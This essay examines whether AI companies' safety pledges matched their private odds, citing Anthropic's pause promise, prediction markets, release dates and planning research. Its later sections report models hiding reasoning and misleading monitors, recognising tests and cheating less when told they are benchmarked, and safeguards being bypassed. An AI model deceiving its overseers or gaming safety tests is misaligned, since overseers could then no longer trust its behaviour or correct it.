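A record of kept and broken pledges does not show what companies expected when they made them. A company that saw a 95% chance of success and failed was unlucky or overconfident, while one that privately gave itself a 10% chance was misleading people from the start. To tell the two apart, outsiders need the company's internal best estimate of what would happen, which companies hardly ever publish.

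### What can count as evidence

The most reliable evidence of what a company expected would be a document from the time, such as a planning memo released through a lawsuit or a leak. Its author would not have known the outcome or been writing for the public. No document giving a company's odds of keeping a major safety pledge appears to have come out this way.

Statements that carry legal penalties rank second. Anthropic's stock market filing is an example, though it concerned the company's models, not its chances of keeping a pledge. Later admissions by named insiders rank third. They address private beliefs directly, but memory is unreliable, and someone who has just dropped a pledge has a reason to remember it as hopeless. An admission deserves more weight if it embarrasses the person making it.

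A company's ordinary forecasts are weaker evidence. Anyone can check them later, but the company may have chosen an early date to impress investors or a late one to protect itself. Employees' statements to outsiders are weaker still, because they may repeat the official line. Anonymous accounts in the press are the weakest, since readers can't judge the sources' access or motives, although they are somewhat stronger when many sources agree.

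For most pledges, outsiders have no evidence of what the company expected. They don't know how likely OpenAI thought it was in July 2023 that it would give its superalignment team a fifth of its compute, or whether Google expected its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro to be late. Anthropic's promise to pause is the only major pledge with several kinds of evidence about what insiders expected.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

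Karnofsky has since said that he saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models from state-backed thieves in time without a long pause or something close to it. He added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leadership saw a "reasonable probability" of crossing the thresholds for that protection within two years. So Anthropic's leaders thought the company might soon have to meet its pledge, and Karnofsky, who was leading the rewrite, opposed the only way he saw to do it.

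Suppose, as an illustration, that Anthropic had a 40% chance of crossing a threshold within two years, a 5% chance of having the protections ready by then, and a 10% chance of waiting if they weren't ready. If it crossed the threshold, it would have had about a 15% chance of keeping its pledge. But it would have had about a 66% chance of going the two years without breaking the pledge, because it might not have crossed the threshold. An executive could truthfully have said that the company would probably not break its pledge in that time, while expecting it to do so if it crossed the threshold.

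When Karnofsky first promoted such policies in 2023, he already thought that security against states would be unachievable if extremely powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the requirement anyway, assuming that companies would object to anything they couldn't do, that some of what looked impossible might turn out to be possible, and that people would otherwise "figure something out". He did not work at Anthropic then, so this was not the company's estimate, but one of the people behind the idea already foresaw circumstances in which the strictest requirements would fail.

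The replacement took more than a year to appear. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Drake Thomas's account of what staff could see, and separately confirmed that the board had approved the change only "very recently".

| Date | Inside Anthropic | In public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Staff differ over how firmly the policy binds the company | Anthropic publishes its promise to pause |
| January 2025 | Many staff can read early discussion of an approach like the later one | The promise stands |
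| February 2025 | Karnofsky begins to push for the change | The promise stands |
| May 2025 | Discussion continues | Anthropic reissues the policy with the promise in it |
| November 2025, at the latest | Even more staff can read drafts close to the final version | The promise stands |
| February 2026 | The board has recently approved the change | Anthropic drops the promise |

Companies discuss many changes that they never make, and Thomas said there was no single moment when the old approach ended. The promise was Anthropic's policy until the board voted. But when the company reissued the text in May 2025, it could have warned readers that it was reconsidering the promise, and it did not. The promise would probably have come due about nine months after Anthropic dropped it, when the company declared that its automated-research threshold had been met.

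Habryka, an outside critic, recalled hearing much more confident claims from Anthropic employees at events. They told him the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it fell short. When he replied that no company could achieve this, many said he lacked the expertise to judge and should defer to Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security work and, they said, thought the company was on track. None of them told him that the promise depended on what rivals did. This account relies on Habryka's memory, and his report of Clinton's view is second-hand. Thomas remembered being fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause relatively unlikely, so not everyone at the company gave the same impression.

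### The market on a pause

Habryka opened a play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023)*, on whether those commitments would make the company delay scaling by at least a month. He did so after Hubinger said there was a reasonable chance of such a pause. The two men were to agree on the answer, and Karnofsky was among the people who could settle a disagreement. The market's implied probability was 21% in February 2025, 11% by October and about zero by April 2026.

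Traders could have expected Anthropic to keep its word and still priced a pause low, because a pause requires the protections to be late *and* the company to wait for them. A price of 11% could mean that the protections had an 11% chance of being late and Anthropic was certain to wait, as it had pledged. It could also mean that they had a 90% chance of being late and Anthropic would wait only about one time in eight, usually breaking its pledge. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security in May 2025 without announcing a pause, which probably explains part of the fall. The market also attracted little money, and Hubinger had said he didn't know whether Anthropic would announce an internal pause.

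Under the market's rules, Habryka would normally resolve the question as "no" if Anthropic replaced its commitments with ones that were not clearly stricter, so the 2026 rewrite left little doubt about the outcome. One commenter expected a pause of a month or two followed by token improvements, and gave only about a 5% chance to a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems. The traders were right that the pledge would not force a pause. Anthropic did delay in November 2026, partly for security and for longer than the market's one-month minimum, but by then it had abandoned the commitments in question.

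### Insincere pledges and outdated ones

A pledge is insincere if the company making it doesn't expect to keep it. A sincere pledge can still fail because the company misjudged the difficulty or circumstances changed.

Anthropic's 2023 promise seems to have been sincere but overconfident. Habryka says employees kept telling him that the protections were achievable even when he said they were not, which is some sign that they believed the promise. Hubinger, who helped draft the policy, thought it might cause a pause. Anthropic later built most of what it had promised for ASL-3.

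Karnofsky points out that the policy appeared when the prospects for strict AI regulation were roughly at their peak, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. This defence is fair but partial, because Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky both predicted that the company would not keep such a commitment, so the pressure on it was foreseeable. Habryka also doubts that the senior employees who reassured him were themselves deceived, since some had helped write the policy.

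Whatever Anthropic believed in 2023, the promise was out of date by 2025. Staff were discussing its replacement, and the person leading that work did not think the company should keep it. A company in this position is mainly failing to disclose that it has become less likely to keep its promise. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI meant to keep its compute pledge. Reports that the superalignment team never received its share are equally consistent with a company that never meant to provide it and one whose managers kept losing arguments over scarce computing power.

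### Dates for research and releases

Companies announce far more dates for products and research than for safety work, and outsiders can usually see whether a company meets them. These dates give some idea of how closely a company's public statements match its expectations, though they are not safety pledges.

In October 2025, OpenAI set two targets for automating its own research, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Reporters described these targets with different levels of implied confidence. MIT Sloan ME wrote in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* that OpenAI was "aiming" to build the systems, while Harvey (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that it was "tracking toward" them. The Information called the dates a very specific prediction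 of what OpenAI expected. Altman described them as internal goals and wrote that the company might totally fail, so OpenAI was not presenting them as dates it would meet even if the work went badly.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result. OpenAI's own figures show that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the system's successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, though its definition allows for human direction. Noam Brown, a senior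 OpenAI researcher, gave the claim some support before the deadline when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, but he is hardly a neutral judge.

The September date looks like a median or a slightly ambitious goal. If it had been a 90% bound, with the same spread as in the engineering example, OpenAI would have had an even chance of finishing by about April. But nobody outside the company knows when the system first met the definition, and a company that writes its own definition can largely choose when it finishes. One success also doesn't show which kind of date it was, because a company meets a median date half the time.

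OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher looks more like a hope. OpenAI reported strong progress towards it, but also said that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement, and that it would slow or stop if the risk became unacceptable. Any estimate of the chance that OpenAI meets the date must therefore allow for the possibility that it could build an automated researcher but decides not to.

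OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, which anyone could download and run, shows how the wording of a date affects whether a company meets it. In June 2025, Altman moved the release from early summer to "later this summer". On 11 July he said OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed more time for safety tests, and he gave no new date. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned launch but still within the summer. The July plan was evidently a best estimate with no margin, while "later this summer" left enough room for a delay. The safety tests were also a good reason to miss the July date, because a company that treats its release dates as firm has less freedom to keep its safety pledges.

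Elon Musk's dates for xAI's largest model have been much less reliable. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, the plan in late 2025 was to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unreleased on 7 December 2026. On 10 November, Musk had said that it might need another two or three months. If he set the original date in mid-November 2025 and it was his median, the work has already taken nearly three times as long as he expected. The chance of an overrun that long would be about 2% with the spread in the engineering example, or about 15% with the wider spread. The date was more likely a hope than a median, though xAI also spent six to eight months rewriting its training software, which Musk may not have planned for.

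Musk's dates for smaller models covered much shorter periods. On 28 July, Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* that Musk expected that model around 7 August, with Grok 4.7 to follow within weeks. By December xAI was testing Grok 4.8, so smaller releases continued while the largest one was delayed. A company knows much more about a model that is nearly finished, so its record on such dates is weak evidence of how well it can predict work a year away.

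The public also sees only the dates that companies choose to reveal. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had moved the planned start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January. Amodei disclosed the original month when he announced the delay. If an ordinary engineering problem had caused the delay, outsiders might never have heard of either date.

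### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

By autumn 2026, some employees were more worried about unreleased models than their companies' public statements suggested. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Sources also said that some models had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

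Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated keeping future models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that staff had these doubts.

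More than two dozen sources is a lot for one article, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Other accounts support the article, however. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In August, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, acknowledged that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". He said this on the record, although he had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

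An unreleased model is not by itself evidence that a company has private doubts. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

These accounts matter for pledges because both companies say they will not release a dangerous model without adequate protection. If the doubtful employees are right, the protections probably won't be ready, and the companies will keep their word almost entirely to the extent that they are willing to wait. The employees who fear that profit will win in effect doubt that they will. So far Anthropic has waited. Six days after the article appeared, Amodei wrote that the company had held back general releases because its defences against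 misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, Johnson reported. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He didn't say what would lead the company to that conclusion, so his statement is closer to a statement of intent than to a pledge.

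### Whether any company pledged less than it expected

The gap between public statements and private expectations differs by the kind of statement, at least in the few cases with any evidence.

| Kind of statement | Best-documented case | Apparent gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended promise to pause | Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | Wide by early 2025: insiders did not expect to do what the text required |
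| Research target | OpenAI's research intern | Small, judging by one outcome that OpenAI graded itself |
| Release date several months away | Grok 5 | Probably wide, with the date closer to a hope than a median |
| Release date days away | OpenAI's open-weight model | Small: a best estimate with no margin |
| Assurance that models are under control | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Some staff are much more worried, but nobody knows how many |

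Most of these statements were more optimistic than those a cautious company would have made, with at least one clear exception. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it planned to obtain regular outside reviews of its Risk Reports as soon as possible, and the first was already under way. But it promised such reviews only for a much higher level of capability. Karnofsky explained that outside review was new and suitable reviewers might not be available, so the company was less likely to regret a late commitment. METR has since reviewed parts of two reports that the promise did not cover.

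In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic similarly promises that its protections against chemical and biological misuse will be at least as rigorous as today's. It plans to improve them but declines to guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. Anthropic also promised less in its compliance framework for California than in the voluntary policy it was following at the time.

In each of these cases, Anthropic promised less than it intended to do, and the promises concerned procedures or protections largely within its control. No company is known to have promised a shorter pause than it privately expected to accept, or a later date for safety work than it expected to meet.

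## Whether a company can know its own odds

Every confidence level proposed so far, from an even chance to near certainty, assumes that a company can estimate how likely it is to keep a pledge. Research on planning suggests that people do this badly even for familiar tasks with no competitors involved.

### The planning fallacy

People tend to believe that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) surveyed 37 Canadian students who were finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would finish, and also estimated when they would finish if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could.

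| Prediction | Average | Students who finished in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If everything went well | 27 days | 11% |
| Best estimate | 34 days | 30% |
| If everything went poorly | 49 days | 49% |

The students actually took 56 days on average, excluding four who still had not finished two semesters later. A company that set its pessimistic bound the way these students did would miss it about half the time. But students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77), and a company can correct for an error that consistent.

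The students were also too confident. In a second study they were 74% certain, on average, of finishing an academic task by the date they gave, and 37% did. In a third they were 84% certain and 44% succeeded. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a later study in which people gave dates they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of meeting. Only 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. The last figure is a problem for the proposal that companies pledge only what they are nearly certain to deliver, because more than half of these people missed a date they were 99% sure of meeting.

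Buehler and his colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 3% were about what might go wrong and 7% were about past experience. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the prediction, the bias disappeared.

Companies have professional planners, which should help, but they also plan in groups and reward speed. The British Psychological Society reported on experiments in which people's estimates became more optimistic after group discussion. The researchers suggested collecting individual forecasts and combining them. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* notes that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse.

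### Correcting an estimate with past projects

The usual remedy is to ignore the details of the project and ask how long similar ones took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this in 1979, and Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the method that grew out of it, reference-class forecasting:

1. Find a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but similar enough to compare.
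2. Work out the distribution of their results.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's experience of planning a school curriculum in Israel. The team's estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had given one of the short estimates himself, without connecting it to what he knew about those teams. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

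The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. For rail, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget must add 40% to the estimated cost. For an 80% chance the addition is 57%, and for 90% it is 68%. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives additions of 10% to 54% for the estimated duration of equipment, software and leading-edge projects. Planners start at the top of the range and come down only with clear, independently verified evidence that they have dealt with the usual causes of delay. *The Green Book 2026*, the Treasury's current manual, tells public bodies to use generic figures only where they have no record of their own past forecasting errors.

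The top of the Treasury's range is the average past overrun, so it does not give a safe date by itself. Applying that overrun to the staff's 12-month estimate in the earlier engineering example gives 12 × 1.54, or about 18.5 months. If durations have the same lognormal shape and spread of 0.5, a few very late projects raise the average above the median by a factor of exp(0.5²/2), or about 1.13. The corrected median is therefore about 16.3 months, and the dates for higher confidence become proportionally later.

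| Confidence of meeting the date | Month, from the staff's estimate | Month, after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 | 16 |
| 80% | 18 | 25 |
| 90% | 23 | 31 |
| 95% | 27 | 37 |
| 99% | 38 | 52 |

If the correction is right, a company that announces month 23 and believes it is 90% sure has about a 75% chance of finishing by then. Its chance of finishing by month 12 is about 27%, close to the students' record.

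The Treasury's figure comes from British public projects of more than twenty years ago, so an AI company should treat it as a placeholder. The spread is also a guess, because a few disasters among projects that mostly finish on time could produce the same 54% average overrun. With a spread of 1.0, the corrected median would be 11 months, but the date for 90% confidence would be month 40. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that the costs of IT projects follow a power law, in which extreme overruns are much more common than in a bell curve. A company that knows only its average overrun therefore can't work out a date it is nearly certain to meet.

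Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that optimism may return after the correction if planners judge, without objective evidence, that their own project is less risky than others in its class. AI companies are likely to be tempted to make this judgment, since most of them think their staff are unusually good.

The method also doesn't help a company that doesn't want an accurate answer. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, where planners skew their forecasts to win approval or money. He thinks the cure for misrepresentation is outside review and penalties for misleading forecasts. An AI company that uses its pledges to recruit staff or avoid regulation has a similar motive to overstate its chances of keeping them.

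### Why safety pledges are harder to forecast

Flyvbjerg concedes that it is harder to find a reference class for new and unfamiliar technologies. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a company has finished n comparable projects, and nothing sets the next one apart from them, the chance that it overruns by no more than the worst of them is

n / (n + 1)

If a company uses the worst outcome among its past projects as a guide, nine projects can support 90% confidence, and ninety-nine are needed for 99%. The public record contains three cases in which a company promised protections for a dangerous model and then had to deliver them, which would support about 75%. Companies have more internal projects to draw on, but those become outdated as AI takes over more of the engineering.

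The deadline for a threshold pledge is also uncertain. Suppose the company in the example expects its model to cross the threshold in month 18, with the same spread of 0.5 around that date. If the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that the protections will be late rises from 21% to 28%. With the corrected median of 16.3 months, it is about 44%. To have a 90% chance of being ready first, the company would have to start when it expected the threshold to be about 40 months away, which is slightly longer than safety frameworks have existed. Better AI may speed up the protective work as well as the arrival of the threshold, but it would also give attackers better tools.

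If the protections are late, the company can still keep its pledge by holding the model back. Its leaders will decide whether to do that, so statistics on late projects don't help predict it. An executive who gives a 70% chance that the company would wait is predicting her own choice, and a listener might reasonably ask why she doesn't make that choice now.

### Promising against the evidence

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in ordinary life. People promise to stay faithful or to quit smoking, even though many who make these promises break them. *The Promising Puzzle* sets out the difficulty: if we should promise only what the evidence indicates we will do, we shouldn't make some of our most important promises.

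Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that we may promise to do something even when the evidence suggests we might fail. He thinks that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will do it. A smoker with good reasons to quit is deciding what to do, so she need not judge whether she will quit only by how often other smokers succeed. In a 3:AM interview, *Evidence agency and bad faith*, he gives resisting temptation as the typical case.

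Holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs is also a case of resisting temptation. On Marušić's view, leaders who have good reasons to wait and have resolved to do so could sincerely promise it, despite the poor record of costly pledges. But those leaders may have left by the time the promise comes due, and their resolve today can't determine what their successors will want. The people relying on the promise aren't making the decision, so they have to predict it, and the record of past pledges remains their best guide. Marušić's argument can therefore show that a company's promise is sincere without giving them much reason to count on it.

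D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, reply that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure usually promise only to try. AI companies often do this, as when the White House signatories agreed to "work toward" sharing information. Marušić objects that it is unclear what such a promise commits anyone to. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), he adds that when the action is entirely up to us, a promise to try disguises a choice as something outside our control.

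An AI company can't guarantee that a research problem will be solved by March, so it should promise only to work on the problem, and name the staff or money it will commit so that outsiders can check. But the company does decide whether to release a model without that solution. A promise to "try" to hold the model back would hide the choice that people want to know about. The company should either promise to wait or say that it might not.

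### Thresholds that nobody can measure well

A company can't keep a threshold pledge on purpose unless it notices that a model has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it said its techniques weren't capable of "giving confident buffer predictions" for the sixfold margin meant to provide early warning. It had used empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It saw minimal risk in this while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step.

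The difficulty goes beyond one company's methods, because a test shows only the least that a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe how GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. With better supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. They also point out that a safety margin works only if weaker, detectable abilities appear well before the dangerous ones, and nobody has shown that they must.

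By February 2026, Anthropic was having trouble judging whether its current model had reached the automated-research threshold, let alone whether the next one would. Its assessments had become so subjective that it did not rely on them alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it kept that promise with its report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic added this promise, which it could be confident of keeping, when it could no longer measure the threshold with confidence.

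Measurement error can also make a company's record look better than it is. Suppose the tests have an 80% chance of revealing that a model is dangerous, and the company has a 95% chance of applying its protections once a danger is revealed. By its own count, the company will keep its pledge at least 95% of the time, but it will apply the protections to only 76% of dangerous models.

### Models that recognise tests

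Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

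There is some evidence that models behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary task with a flawed scoring system, so its low rates of cheating on tests designed to catch it may overstate its honesty.

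Anthropic's own analysis of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

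It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects. This may be consistent with the Fable result, because the line added there also described what the benchmark measured.

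A planner whose projects always run late can add months to the next schedule. But if a company's tests may make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, the company doesn't know which way to adjust its estimate. This uncertainty weakens any pledge that depends on a test of behaviour, including xAI's promise not to deploy models that lie more than half the time on one honesty test. A model that detects that test could pass it and still lie to users.

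### Which pledges can have honest odds

Companies can give reasonable odds for reports and other routine procedures. They control the work and repeat it every few months, so they soon have a record they can use to correct their estimates. The odds should still allow for small slips such as Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024.

Spending is also predictable, but for a different reason, which is that it depends mostly on the company's own decisions. A company that promises a tenth of its computing power to safety research can improve the odds of keeping that promise by signing contracts or putting the money where later managers can't redirect it. If it won't do either, it should count that as evidence that it may not keep the promise.

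Estimates of the odds will be rougher for engineering projects with a clear finish. A company can start with its staff's individual estimates, correct them using its past overruns, and allow more time than feels necessary. Public dates may help a little. In the second study by Buehler and his colleagues, 81% of students with an outside deadline met it, while only 39% of these students finished by the date they had predicted. The deadlines were on average more than twice as far away as the predicted dates, so much of the students' success may have come from the extra time.

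Nobody can yet give reliable odds that protections will hold against future attackers. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) says that the UK government's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But between two generations of models, the time its experts needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours. A company could use figures like these to estimate the chance that a particular team, given forty hours, will fail to get past its next model's safeguards. It has no comparable data on attackers who will have better AI and months to work. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not states.

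The odds of controlling a misaligned model are even harder to estimate, because the model may be trying to defeat the measurement. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each method falls short. A company can say how likely it is to carry out these checks on time, but it has no record of comparable cases to support a claim that it is 95% sure its next model will be under control.
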